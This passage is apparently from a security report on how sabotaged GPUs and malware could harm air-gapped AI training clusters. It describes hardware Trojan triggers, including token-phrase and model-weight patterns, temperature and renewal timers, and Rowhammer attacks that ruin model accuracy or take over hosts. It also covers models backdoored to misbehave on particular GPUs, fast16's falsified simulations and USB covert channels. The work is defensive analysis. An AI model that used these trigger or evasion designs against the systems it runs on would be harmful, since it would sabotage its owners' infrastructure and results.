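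A longer pattern solves the attacker's problem. At the same rate, a 128-bit pattern would match random data about once in 10^19 years, nearly a billion times the age of the universe. Real data is not random, so the attacker would have to avoid values that are very common, such as long runs of zeros.

Someone can also build a rare trigger from short patterns. *TroPUF* (2026), which evaluates Trojans in circuits that give each chip a unique identity, includes a trigger that fires only after three particular inputs arrive in the right order. A wrong input resets the sequence, which makes the trigger rare. At a trillion comparisons a second, a single 32-bit pattern would match random data more than 200 times a second, but three in a row would match only once in about 2.5 billion years. The paper also describes a trigger that first combines parts of the input into a shorter value and then compares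 that value with a hidden constant.

A trigger that requires an exact match could fail if software slightly changes the data before it reaches the circuit. One of the triggers in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) therefore accepts values close to the secret one. This makes accidental activation more likely, but not by enough to matter for a long pattern. With a 128-bit trigger that tolerated up to three wrong bits, a chance match would still take about 30 trillion years.

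A hidden modification could be set off by a pattern in the data an isolated machine receives, such as the training text, model files and documents its owner brings in, or the questions its users type. These people could supply the pattern without knowing it.

Model files are probably the easiest way for an attacker to deliver a trigger, because software can copy a model's numbers to the GPU unchanged. Eight neighbouring 16-bit numbers would hold a 128-bit pattern, and changing eight numbers among billions might have no visible effect on the model. Smith and Ingram recommend checking digital signatures on downloaded models, but a valid signature would not reveal a pattern the publisher had added.

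Attackers already use model files to get malicious code onto other people's computers. Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024 researchers discovered more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Those files attacked the computer that opened them and did not involve hardware Trojans, so they are evidence only that people download models from strangers and that some attackers exploit this.

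Text reaches the GPU less directly, because a language model's software first turns it into tokens, which are numbers that each represent a word or part of a word. Different models use different numbering, but an attacker who knew the numbering could choose a strange phrase of eight tokens as a trigger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are more possible eight-token phrases than 128-bit patterns. The phrase could arrive in a web page the owner collected for training, or in a document a user pasted into a question. This is an inference from how language models process text, and nobody appears to have demonstrated it with an altered GPU.

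### Scrambling the data

Waksman and Sethumadhavan also proposed scrambling data before it enters a circuit that might contain a Trojan. This is easy if the circuit only stores or moves data. The chip combines each number with a random one on the way in and reverses the operation on the way out, so the circuit never receives the attacker's pattern.

Scrambling is harder if the circuit has to calculate something, because the answer must still be correct after unscrambling. This is possible with squaring, for example. To square 3, the chip could first multiply it by a random number such as 5 and send 15 to the circuit. The circuit, which never receives the 3, returns 225, and the chip divides that by 25, the square of 5, to get 9.

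The chip can defeat triggers that need a sequence of requests by changing the order of requests or inserting harmless extra ones. A memory controller whose trigger is 50 particular requests in order would then almost certainly never receive that sequence. Some requests have to stay in order for a program to work, so for those the chip can only insert extra ones.

The two researchers designed a small microcontroller with all these defences, which increased its silicon area by less than 8%. Scrambling worked for every part except the adder, which they protected by duplicating it. That exception matters for GPUs, whose main job is to multiply and add. The scheme also needs a source of random numbers that the attacker can't predict, and someone trustworthy has to add the defences after everyone else has finished the design. A malicious foundry could still leave the defences out.

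A GPU's owner can't add scrambling circuits, but can change some of the data. Converting a model to a different number format changes most of its stored values. Software can also rearrange the neurons within a layer, which changes the order of the values but not the model's output, apart from tiny rounding differences. Either step should break a trigger pattern that depends on exact values stored next to each other. Nobody appears to have tested this as a defence against hardware Trojans, and an attacker who expected a particular conversion could design the pattern to survive it.

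### Recognising a workload or a machine

Stuxnet detected its target from the equipment attached to the controller, and Nvidia's RTX 3060 detected cryptocurrency mining from the calculations it was running. A modification in a data-centre GPU could perhaps be triggered by an unusual size of calculation, a certain number of connected GPUs or the chip's own identity number. The identity number would be the most precise trigger, but only an attacker who knew which chips the target would receive could use it.

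This kind of trigger is hard for an owner to prevent because it responds to the work the GPU is meant to do. Standard benchmarks would miss it if the attacker chose a trigger they don't contain. Running the real workload before relying on the machine is more likely to set it off, unless the attacker has combined it with a timer. Amgain and colleagues suggest combinations like this for their HAMLOCK attack, including a payload that activates only after months of operation in a military system.

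The GPU can also trigger a modification hidden somewhere else. Different GPU models round numbers slightly differently, so the same AI model can give very slightly different results on each. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, altered AI models so that one of these differences changed the final answer to a chosen input. The same file then gave different predictions on different types of GPU, although nobody had tampered with the GPUs. An organisation that tests a model on an ordinary computer and then carries it to an isolated cluster could miss this kind of backdoor, because the two machines may contain different chips.

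### Heat and other physical conditions

A physical condition such as heat can trigger a hidden modification without any added logic. *Temperature-Based Hardware Trojan For Ring-Oscillator-Based TRNGs* (Ghandali, Holcomb and Paar, 2019) describes a change to the design of a random-number generator in which three signals travel around a ring. The generator produces random numbers from the unpredictable time before two of the signals collide. The change alters the electrical properties of a few transistors so that one signal starts late when the chip is hot. The signals then collide almost immediately, and the output becomes largely predictable.

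In simulations, the altered generator passed all seven randomness tests at 25 and 60 °C but failed four of them at 120 °C. Someone who understood the change would have an 85% chance of guessing a 128-bit key generated at 120 °C within about 34 million attempts. A heavier workload also warms the chip, so an attacker wouldn't necessarily need to heat the room.

A data-centre GPU normally slows down or shuts off well before 120 °C, so an attacker would have to pick a lower trigger temperature. But makers and buyers often run new GPUs at full load to find weak ones, and the heat from those tests could set off the trigger. The usable temperature range may therefore be quite narrow. Waksman and Sethumadhavan's defences would not stop a temperature trigger, since they apply only to digital triggers.

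Other physical triggers require an attacker to get close enough to send a signal, so preventing their use depends on physical security rather than the air gap. *SenTrojan* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Trojans in 14 sensors, triggered by signals such as light, sound and radio interference. The triggers worked more than 95% of the time on average, and the sensors then stopped working or gave false readings. To avoid discovery at the factory, one version activated only if the signal lasted longer than a normal test. Servers also contain temperature and power sensors, but the paper did not test the attack on a GPU server.

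### A renewal that never arrives

A modification can also be set off when an expected event stops happening. Each time the event occurs, it restarts a timer, and the payload activates if the timer runs out. Engineers use the same mechanism, called a watchdog timer, to restart frozen computers, and *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* lists it as a Trojan trigger. An offline licence that expires works in much the same way.

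The best real example is the control software of Polish trains made by Newag, which three security researchers examined after some of the trains failed to start following repairs by other companies. 404 Media's *Polish hackers explain exactly how they fixed trains that the manufacturer bricked* reports that the code locked a train if it stood idle for 21 days, or if its GPS receiver placed it at a competitor's repair yard. But PC Gamer's *They're putting DRM in trains now* quotes one of the researchers as saying that a train locked if it went more than 10 days without travelling at 60 km/h or more for at least three minutes. The two figures may refer to different versions of the code.

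Newag denied disabling the trains and demanded that operators withdraw the repaired ones from service, according to 404 Media's *Polish hackers repaired trains the manufacturer artificially bricked*. If the researchers are right, the trains are an example of commercial equipment with hidden triggers that needed no instructions over a network. The researchers could extract and read the software containing the triggers, which is much easier than finding a trigger in a chip.

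For an isolated GPU, the attacker could hide the renewal in a routine driver update. An owner who stopped installing updates would then set off the payload. Air-gapped sites often update late, so the attacker would need to allow a long interval between renewals to avoid setting off the payload at sites that still install updates.

### The cost of acting without contact

An attacker who can't contact the machine has to make most decisions before it ships. A timer set for 556 days might run out long before the crisis it was meant for, or after the owner has replaced the GPU. Thousands of altered GPUs could also fail on the same day if the owner switched them on together, which would do more damage but look much less like ordinary breakdowns.

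Data triggers give the attacker some choice of timing. The attacker could wait for years and then publish a document or model that contains the pattern, but could not know whether or when anyone would carry it across the air gap. A renewal trigger lets the attacker postpone the payload by continuing to supply updates, but only if the owner's administrators install each one.

Cancelling an attack is harder still. Stuxnet's developers had no way to call off the attack once the code was inside a controller, and a hardware Trojan with a simple timer would have the same limitation. The Polish researchers found that a combination of buttons in the driver's cab unlocked the trains, but someone had to be in the cab to press them. An attacker could build a similar cancellation code into a GPU, but the owner might discover it.

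The attacker also can't correct mistakes. The researcher quoted by PC Gamer said the trains' idle timer produced false positives, and each unexplained failure gives an owner another reason to investigate. If nothing happens, the attacker may not know whether the trigger failed, the owner removed the altered part, or the payload worked without anyone noticing. A second trigger would guard against the first one failing, but it would need more circuitry and create another way for the payload to go off by accident.

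## What harm could a modified GPU do without a connection?

A modified GPU with no connection could shut down, run slowly, give wrong results or weaken encryption. Only stealing data would require a way out of the isolated network. Wrong results are probably the most serious of the four harms, because an owner might rely on them for months before noticing. Researchers have corrupted the results of real GPUs in the laboratory, and malware from around 2005 altered engineering calculations on ordinary computers. There is no publicly known case of someone modifying a GPU to give wrong results.

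The table ranks the possible payloads by how much they depend on a connection.

| Payload | Does it need a connection? | Would the owner notice? | Best public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown or damage | No | Immediately | Laboratory attacks on unmodified GPUs and server processors |
| Slowdown | No | Probably, by comparing speeds | A limit that Nvidia announced and built into a gaming card |
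| Silently wrong results | No | Perhaps never, if the errors are small | Real malware on ordinary computers, and laboratory attacks on GPUs |
| Weakened encryption | Not to do the damage, but the attacker must obtain the encrypted data | Very unlikely | Laboratory work on ordinary processors |
| Theft of data | Yes, or a person who carries the data out | Depends on the way out | Laboratory theft between programs on one GPU |

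### Shutdown, damage and slowdown

A shutdown is probably the easiest payload to build, because GPUs can already stop themselves when they overheat or detect certain memory errors. Altered firmware could report such an error when none had occurred, making the GPU look faulty to its owner. An owner with spares could quickly replace one disabled GPU, but would have no working replacements if every GPU in the cluster had the same modification and trigger.

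Permanent damage is harder to achieve, but in 2023 Zitai Chen and David Oswald of the University of Birmingham demonstrated an attack that destroyed a Supermicro server's processor by using the server's management connections to raise the processor's supply voltage far above its limit. GPU boards also have adjustable voltage regulators, so malicious firmware might be able to damage a GPU the same way. This is only an inference, because manufacturers don't usually publish the limits on how far firmware can raise the voltage.

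A slowdown could do more harm than a shutdown because it might last longer. A GPU can recognise one kind of work and run it at half speed, as Nvidia's RTX 3060 did. A saboteur would choose a smaller reduction. If GPUs ran 10% slower, a training run planned for 60 days would take almost 67, and the owner might blame the network or the software. In a large training run, the GPUs share out each step of the calculation and wait for the slowest one to finish, so a few modified GPUs could hold back thousands of normal ones. The owner could find them by timing each GPU separately, unless the modified GPUs recognised the test and ran at full speed.

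### What one wrong bit does to a number

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which it multiplies by its input to produce an answer. Many models store each weight in 16 bits as a floating-point number, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, five give an exponent E between 0 and 31, and ten give a fraction F between 0 and 1,023. For ordinary values, the number is

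2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1,024)

with a minus sign in front if the sign bit is 1. A weight of 0.5 has an exponent of 14 and a fraction of 0, because 2^(−1) × 1 = 0.5. The effect of one wrong bit depends on which bit it is.

| Bit that flips | E | F | Weight becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 14 | 1 | About 0.5005 |
| Top fraction bit | 14 | 512 | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | 14 | 0 | −0.5 |
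| Lowest exponent bit | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Top exponent bit | 30 | 0 | 32,768 |

Turning on the top exponent bit, which is worth 16, multiplies a weight by 2^16, or 65,536, so 0.5 becomes 32,768. Nearly all weights in a typical model are smaller than 2, so their top exponent bit is 0 and flipping it always enlarges them. Each neuron adds up many products of weights and inputs. If a thousand of these products are each between −1 and 1, their total can't exceed 1,000, and a single product of 32,768 overwhelms the rest. The neuron then outputs a huge value almost regardless of the input. Later layers multiply that value again, and the format can't hold anything above 65,504, so the calculation may end in infinity.

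Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the weight by about 0.1%. Rounding a number near 0.5 to fit into 16 bits can change it by half that amount, and models work well despite the rounding. One slightly wrong weight among millions therefore usually doesn't visibly affect the answer.

### Flipping bits in a real GPU

Researchers have tested this on real hardware with Rowhammer, an attack that exploits a weakness in ordinary memory chips. These chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in closely packed rows. If a program rapidly reads one row many thousands of times, charge leaks from the neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. The program doesn't need permission to access the data it changes.

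In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia RTX A6000 for workstations. They attacked each of four banks (sections of a memory chip) for about 30 hours and flipped only eight bits. They then used four of those bit flips to attack five well-known image models with 16-bit weights.

The damage depended on which part of the weight the flips hit. A flip in the top exponent bit cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%, and a flip in the same position at another memory location cut it to 0.02%. Guessing would score about 0.1%, since the models choose between 1,000 categories. Flips in the fraction lowered no model's accuracy by more than 0.08 percentage points, even though one of those bits changed the weight by 3% to 6%, much more than the lowest bit would.

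These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each of which moved the model in memory so that the flip hit a different weight. On average, Lin and colleagues destroyed more than 99% of the models' accuracy within eight attempts. However, they had switched off the card's error correction, and they had to run their own program on the GPU that held the victim's model. On an air-gapped network, that program would have to come from an insider or from software that someone carried in.

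In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used the same weakness to gain much more control. They flipped a bit in the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data is in memory. This let their program read and change everything in the GPU's memory, so they could alter code instead of weights. They disabled one branch (an instruction that decides which part of a program runs next) in the Nvidia library that does much of the arithmetic for AI software. The accuracy of all five image models fell from 57–80% to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%.

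The library contained 5,436 candidate instructions, and a day of altering them at random, about 1,000 attempts, did not produce a change that ruined every model. A systematic search then found one in under two hours. The researchers call the attack stealthy because users can't inspect code in the GPU's memory. The altered code may be hard to find, but anyone who read the model's answers would know that something had failed, because the model would be wrong 99.9% of the time.

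The same experiment showed that a compromised GPU can take over the rest of the server. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where Nvidia's driver, which runs on the host with full privileges, accepts values from the GPU without checking them. By changing those values, they gained complete control of the host. The attack worked even when the IOMMU, a hardware feature that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach, was switched on. A GPU with malicious firmware could presumably send such values without a Rowhammer attack. It could then alter files or results on the host too, without a network connection.

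All these attacks exploited GPUs that nobody had tampered with. They are good evidence of what corrupted memory can do to a model or a server, but not of a backdoor in any GPU.

### Why lasting sabotage needs small errors in one direction

Large errors are easy to notice. A model that always gives the wrong answer fails its first test, and a training run whose numbers become infinite stops or produces obvious nonsense. Engineers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to the last good copy and lose only hours or days of work.

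Small random errors tend to cancel out. Suppose a GPU adds up a million numbers of the same size, and each is 0.1% too high or too low at random. The total will typically be wrong by only about 0.0001%. If every number is 0.1% too high, the total is also 0.1% too high, which is a thousand times worse. Each training step also partly corrects small errors from earlier steps, because it adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes.

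A saboteur who wants the damage to last would therefore need errors that push the result in a consistent direction but are small enough to look believable. For an AI model, this might mean slightly worse answers on one subject but normal scores on standard tests. Designing such errors would be much harder than flipping an exponent bit, because the attacker would have to know how a small change in the arithmetic affects one kind of answer. The published GPU attacks have either ruined models completely or made them give wrong answers to a few chosen inputs. The idea that a modified GPU could make a large model subtly worse in a planned way is still an inference.

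### What error correction can and can't stop

Nvidia's main advice to owners worried about Rowhammer was to switch on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits with the data. The workstation cards that researchers have studied seem to store one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data, which is enough to repair one wrong bit and to detect two. Three wrong bits can produce the same pattern as a single error elsewhere. The hardware then changes a bit that was correct and records a successful repair. This is an example of silent data corruption, in which hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error.

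*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced enough flips to defeat this protection. Earlier attacks read every row in their pattern about equally often, so they spent most of their time on decoy rows, which divert the memory's built-in defences. The new attack read the rows next to the target up to 6.6 times as often. With ECC off, it caused between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. Most flips were isolated, but in 387 cases two fell within the same 16 bytes, and in two cases three did.

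With ECC on, four banks of an RTX A6000 produced 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one silent error. Each detected error ended every program on the card, which then needed a reset. This happened about once an hour, and the researchers estimated that a cloud operator would lose 22.7% of the machine's working time to the resets. After nine such errors in one bank within 18 hours, the card marked itself as defective. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reported half that crash rate in August, but its figure came from a single bank.

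Lin and colleagues also took control of the host with ECC on. After detecting an error, the card waits about 10 milliseconds before it stops the running programs, which was long enough for the attack if the host's IOMMU was off. The silent error worked even with the IOMMU on, because nothing stopped the program. The researchers tested the takeover with ECC on only on the A6000, because their cloud provider did not let them switch ECC on for the A4000, A4500 and A5000. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* nevertheless reported that it works on all four cards with ECC on.

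ECC would offer even less protection against a malicious circuit. It checks whether data has changed since the GPU stored it. If a circuit altered a number before the GPU calculated the check bits, those bits would match the wrong number and ECC would detect no error. This follows from how ECC works, though no one seems to have tried it on a GPU.

### Are data-centre GPUs vulnerable to these attacks?

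No published Rowhammer attack has flipped bits in a data-centre GPU that uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the die in the A100 and H100. Press reports have been less clear. The Next Web wrote that the researchers found no flips on HBM cards but also repeated another outlet's claim that the takeover can still work on the A100.

Lin and colleagues tried GPUHammer on an A100 in 2025 and got no flips in four banks. The stronger GPUThor attack also got none on an A30, an HBM card with the same type of die as the A100. The GPUThor researchers still reasoned that the takeover would work on an A100 if someone could produce three flips close together, which they did not do. The A100 can limit the damage from a detected error to the program that caused it, but its error correction is no stronger than the A6000's.

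HBM is probably not immune. Lin and colleagues cite other researchers who used special test equipment to flip bits in an older generation of HBM. This took about 20,000 activations of a row, compared with about 12,300 on the A6000. HBM cards may have better defences against rapid reading, or error correction inside the memory chips that hides single flips. Lin and colleagues also point out that Nvidia's security notice suggests several generations may be affected, including the H100's. None of the three papers reports a test on an H100, so its resistance is unknown.

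### A model that gives different answers on different GPUs

An attacker can also make a correctly working GPU produce a wrong answer by altering only the model, as Möller and colleagues did. They exploited rounding differences that arise because different GPUs add numbers in different orders. In one calculation whose exact answer is 1, an A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905.

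Such a tiny difference normally doesn't matter, because a model's top answer scores far above its second. Möller and colleagues first adjusted the model until its top two answers for one chosen image were almost tied. They then reordered some of the model's internal calculations, or flipped up to five bits in its weights, until rounding differences made the model give one of those answers on one GPU and the other on a different GPU.

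The researchers tested three image models on five Nvidia GPU set-ups, with 100 attempts for each pair. More than 94% of the attempts succeeded for almost every pair. The exception was one model whose results were identical to the last bit on a whole A100 and on an A100 divided between users. The altered models typically kept 99.8% of their original performance. The method succeeded more than half the time with up to four chosen images in the same model, but became ineffective with more.

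The attack could therefore make a model misidentify a few particular images on one kind of GPU but could not make it worse in general. It also complicates any investigation, because if two types of GPU give different results for the same input, the difference may come from the model rather than from a modified GPU.

### fast16, malware that changed the results of simulations

The malware fast16 subtly altered the results of engineering software on Windows computers. This is the closest known case to the errors a saboteur would want from a modified GPU, although fast16 did not change any hardware and what it achieved is unknown.

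SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, published the first public analysis of the malware, *fast16* (2026), in April 2026. The malware's main parts have build dates from July and August 2005. Someone had uploaded one of them to a public malware-scanning service almost a decade before the analysis, but hardly any antivirus product recognised it. The name fast16 had also appeared in a 2017 leak of NSA material, in a list of drivers that the agency's operators might find on computers they had broken into, with an instruction to carry on. The entry suggests that the NSA knew about the malware, but it doesn't establish who wrote it.

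The important part was a driver that started with Windows and monitored every program file the computer opened. It selected programs built with Intel's software tools, compared their code with 101 rules, and changed any matching instructions as Windows read the file from the disk. Most of the rules were for redirecting the program. One inserted a block of floating-point arithmetic that multiplied the numbers in three of the program's internal lists, so the program kept running normally but produced different results.

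SentinelLABS searched a large collection of software from the period and found fewer than ten files that matched two or more of the rules. The best matches included LS-DYNA, a program for simulating crashes and explosions, as well as one package for designing buildings and another for modelling water. The researchers could not tell which program was the target.

Symantec's *Fast16* later confirmed LS-DYNA and a similar program, AUTODYN, as targets. Symantec also found that the malware's main attacks acted only when the simulation included high explosives and the simulated material reached a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium normally has a density of about 19, and Symantec says that only the shock inside an implosion weapon would compress it to 30. It therefore concluded that the attackers wanted to disrupt nuclear weapons research.

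This condition worked like the trigger in a hardware Trojan. Steel has a density of about 8, so an engineer who checked the software by simulating a car crash would have gotten correct results. Only the research that the attackers wanted to disrupt would have produced wrong results.

Some of the errors also grew gradually. In one version for LS-DYNA, the malware began reducing the calculated pressure at a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre, and the reduction grew with density until the pressure would have been 1% of its true value at 60. If the reduction grew linearly, the pressure at 33 would be about 10% too low, which might look plausible on a graph. When Symantec ran a simulation that reached 33, the material compressed more than it should have. Another part of the malware cut some values straight to a tenth.

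Running the same simulation on a second computer would normally expose errors like these, but the malware copied itself to other Windows computers on the same network, mostly by exploiting weak or standard administrator passwords. SentinelLABS thinks the purpose was to make the whole site produce the same wrong results, so that comparing two computers wouldn't reveal the errors. The malware avoided computers with certain security products and, according to Symantec, stayed inside the target's network. It needed little from outside, since its rules specified which programs to change and the simulation itself triggered the errors.

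Neither company names a victim or reports any measured harm. Symantec notes that a changed value in a simulation would be inconsistent with the others, which an expert might notice. The rules fall into nine or ten groups for different versions of the software, and one group for an older version seems to have been added after a group for a newer one. Symantec raises the possibility that a user noticed strange results and went back to the older version, which the attackers then targeted as well.

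SentinelLABS dates fast16 to at least five years before Stuxnet, while Symantec dates it to about two years before. They may be counting from different points, since Stuxnet was in circulation by 2007 but nobody discovered it until 2010.

This attack would be hard to reproduce with a malicious circuit in a GPU. The fast16 driver could read the program's code and find the places that handled pressure and density, but a circuit that multiplies numbers receives no information about what they represent. Altered driver software or a tampered maths library would be more realistic, because both have access to the program's code. The lesson about cross-checks applies more directly to GPUs, because those in a cluster are usually the same model. If they all had the same modification, repeating a calculation on a neighbouring GPU could give the same wrong answer.

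### How often hardware gives wrong results by accident

GPUs also produce silent errors without any sabotage, usually because of small manufacturing defects or wear. Companies that train large models have published a few figures, which count the problem in different ways:

- In July 2025, Meta's engineers put the rate of faults that cause silent data corruption at roughly one per thousand devices.
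- In 2024, Meta reported on 54 days of training its Llama 3 model with 16,384 H100s. It attributed six of 419 unexpected interruptions to silent data corruption.
- In December 2023, Google's report on its first Gemini models said that it expected such errors to affect training every week or two. Google used its own accelerators, called TPUs, instead of GPUs.

Meta's figures for Llama 3 work out to one error every nine days across the whole cluster. At that rate, the owner of 1,000 GPUs would expect one about every 147 days. The true rate must be higher, because these figures include only detected errors.

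Accidental hardware errors don't always ruin a model. In 2025, researchers at Amazon compared training on healthy machines with training on machines known to produce silent errors. Most of the errors were small, but the models trained on the faulty machines ended up with different weights, and some runs had sudden jumps in their error rate.

These accidental faults could help a saboteur, since an engineer who finds one wrong result will reasonably suspect a bad chip. But accidental faults tend to come from a few defective chips, and removing those chips solves the problem. If the same calculation went wrong on many GPUs, engineers would instead suspect a design mistake or a software bug, and would suspect sabotage only after ruling those out.

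### Weakened encryption and stolen data

A modified chip could weaken encryption inside an isolated network, but an attacker would benefit only after obtaining the encrypted data. An air-gapped organisation may still send such data outside, for example on backup disks or over a leased line between two secure sites. If the chip had generated easily guessed keys, as Becker's altered random-number generator and Google's altered AMD microcode would on CPUs, an attacker who copied the data could decrypt it.

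GPUs are less exposed because the host's processor usually creates the keys, but some GPUs do handle them. Nvidia's cuPQC library runs newer kinds of encryption on a GPU, and Lin and colleagues used GPUBreach to steal its private keys. Each key stayed in the GPU's memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds, and the attack captured it in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges. A GPU with a backdoor could copy every key as it arrived, so it would not depend on lucky timing.

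GPUBreach also copied the weights of a language model that another program was running on the same GPU. This was theft only in a limited sense, because the data stayed inside one machine. A modified GPU could collect a lot of data this way, including the owner's models and users' questions, but on an isolated network it could send that data out only through a covert channel such as heat or radio noise.

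A stolen encryption key would be easier to hide on a GPU than a stolen model. A key may take up only 32 bytes, which would easily fit in the flash memory on the GPU's board, while a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 gigabytes. The GPU could store the key and report itself as defective, as the A6000 did after repeated memory errors, and the owner might send it back to the supplier with the key still inside. This scenario is inferred from features that GPUs already have. A site could prevent it by destroying its failed parts.

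## What does an air gap prevent, and what does it leave open?

An air gap stops an attacker from breaking in over the internet, controlling a hidden modification remotely, learning what the modification did, or copying out large files over a network. It doesn't stop sabotage that arrived inside the hardware or that someone carries in later, because sabotage can work without any contact with the attacker. Malware has crossed air gaps many times, almost always on USB drives. Researchers have used radio, light, sound and heat to send small amounts of data out of isolated computers, but nobody has publicly confirmed malware doing this in a real attack.

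### What isolation takes away from an attacker

An air gap stops outsiders from connecting directly to a server to exploit its flaws. The MegaRAC flaw, for example, let anyone who could connect to a server's BMC bypass its login. An air-gapped server can still have this flaw, but an attacker has to get a person, a device or malware inside the isolated network before exploiting it.

An air gap also prevents a hidden modification from receiving instructions or reporting back over a network. Ordinary malware, by contrast, often starts as a small program that sends attackers details about the computer it has reached and downloads whatever they decide to send. This lets them choose when to act and correct mistakes.

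An air gap also makes large files much harder to steal. A one-gigabit internet connection could send out a one-terabyte model file in a little over two hours. Without a network link, somebody has to carry the file out.

There is some evidence that isolation works. South Korea began separating government networks from the internet in 2008. *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) cites reports from the government and financial authorities that security incidents fell significantly after separation rules took effect. The survey gives no figures, and a government has an interest in reporting that its own rules worked. The survey also cites the 2016 hack of the Ministry of National Defense as an example of how separated networks can still be breached.

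### What still gets in

An isolated cluster needs deliveries for as long as it runs. The table lists what each kind of delivery could bring in or trigger. Most of the GPU attacks listed are inferences, so the last column gives the closest public evidence from other equipment.

| What enters | What it could deliver | What it could set off | Closest public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hardware | A hardware Trojan, an added component or altered firmware | Nothing further, as it carries its own trigger | Intercepted network equipment, and Trojans in simpler laboratory chips |
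| Firmware and driver updates | Malicious code with a valid signature | A circuit that responds to the new code, or to updates that stop coming | Backdoors in Juniper's official releases |
| Model files and datasets | Malware on the host, or a model with a backdoor | A circuit that responds to a pattern in the data | Malicious model files on Hugging Face |
| Replacement parts | The same as new hardware | A modification that checks which parts are present | A test in which altered BMC firmware stayed on a rented server |
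| Technicians' laptops | Malware on the host or the BMC, or old firmware with known flaws | A modification that responds to a command on the internal network | Stuxnet, which contractors may have carried |
| Removable drives | Malware on the computer that opens them | A circuit that responds to a pattern in a copied file | Many cases of espionage |
| People | Any of the above, or tampering by hand | Almost anything, for example by typing a phrase | Press reports of a recruit at Natanz |

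A replacement part arrives when the cluster is already running, so its supplier may know exactly where it is going.

Updates are probably the closest thing to a command channel that an air gap leaves open. They arrive repeatedly, they run with high privileges, and administrators usually install the same update on every GPU of a given type.

Model files and datasets can't change a GPU's circuits, but they could carry a trigger for a malicious circuit already built into it. They are by far the largest deliveries across the air gap, and a training set may contain terabytes of text that nobody has read in full. Malware scanners look for code that attacks the host, so they are unlikely to flag an odd phrase or a few unusual weights that act as the trigger.

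### Malware built for isolated networks

The best overview of real attacks is from ESET (2021), a Slovak security company, which compared the 17 publicly known sets of malware built to communicate with air-gapped computers. Four came to light in the first half of 2020. All 17 used USB drives to cross the gap, attacked Windows and were designed for espionage, although at least one could also carry out sabotage. More than three-quarters used malicious shortcut files or Windows' feature for starting programs automatically from a drive.

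Most of this malware depended on an employee unknowingly carrying an infected USB drive between an internet-connected computer and an isolated one. In rarer cases no connected computer was involved, which suggests that the attackers had a helper on site. About half of the 17 could only send data out. They looked for a fixed list of things, and the attackers could not send them new commands. Most of the others accepted only a few commands, such as stealing files whose names matched a pattern.

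Ramsay is a typical example. According to Schneier's *Ramsay Malware*, it collected Word, PDF and ZIP files in a hidden folder for later theft. Some versions also attached copies of themselves to every program on removable drives and shared folders, which is probably how it reached isolated machines. An administrator who carried a driver installer on such a drive could have carried Ramsay too. Infecting the installer would have invalidated its digital signature, but this would have helped only if someone checked the signature.

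SecurityWeek reports that ESET attributed Ramsay and an earlier tool, Retro, to a hacking group called DarkHotel. ESET is confident that groups with considerable resources and skill were behind all 17. Three are known only from Vault 7, a leak of CIA documents, and ESET never found a working copy of any of them.

Other counts are higher than ESET's. *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) refers to more than 25 reported pieces of malware that targeted highly secured or isolated networks. ESET counted only malware with its own means of communicating across the gap, which may explain much of the difference. Mordechai Guri, of Ben-Gurion University in Israel, ran many of the best-known experiments on getting data out of air-gapped computers.

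A single infected drive can create a lot of cleanup work, even if it does little else. Conference slides by Guri describe how the worm Agent.btz entered US military networks through a laptop attached to Central Command's network. It spread to classified systems, and the Pentagon spent nearly a year removing it.

In 2024 ESET described a newer case. A group called GoldenJackal had attacked a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019 and again in 2021, then a government organisation in an EU country from May 2022 to March 2024. The group developed two separate toolsets for isolated computers in five years, which ESET considers unusual. The embassy attack is a good illustration of how attackers can exchange messages with a computer that has no connection:

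1. Malware on an internet-connected computer copied itself to any USB drive that someone plugged in, probably disguised as one of the drive's own folders.
2. An employee plugged the drive into an isolated computer and opened the false folder. The malware recorded details of that computer on the drive.
3. When the drive returned to the connected computer, the malware sent those details to the attackers, whose server replied with further programs.
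4. On the drive's next visit, the isolated computer ran those programs without anyone opening anything.

ESET inferred parts of this sequence. It never found the component that copied itself to the drives or the one that must have collected files from the isolated computer, and it doesn't know how the attackers first got into the connected computer.

GoldenJackal's method let it do almost everything that isolation is supposed to prevent, including sending new instructions and receiving reports, but only as fast as employees moved the drive. Each trip could carry out only as much data as fit in the drive's free space. Guri also mentions other malware that spread to isolated networks on infected USB drives. Kaspersky found it in August 2023 and attributed it to a group called APT31.

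None of these cases involved a modified GPU. GPU servers mostly run Linux, and ESET had found malware components of this kind only for Windows. That is only modestly reassuring, because an administrator may well prepare updates on a Windows laptop, and attackers could write malware for Linux.

### Sending data out through radio, light, sound and heat

A covert channel sends data through something not meant for communication. Malware can create one by varying something a computer already gives off. In the simplest scheme, it keeps a component busy for a moment to send a 1 and leaves it idle to send a 0. A nearby receiver records the changes and converts them back into data.

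In RAMBO, Guri made ordinary PCs emit radio signals by writing to memory in bursts. A radio receiver 3 metres away could pick up 1,000 bits a second, with 2–4% of them wrong. At about a tenth of that speed, the signal reached 7 metres without errors. *Mind The Gap* (2024) lists related experiments that used network cables, disk cables and power lines as transmitters.

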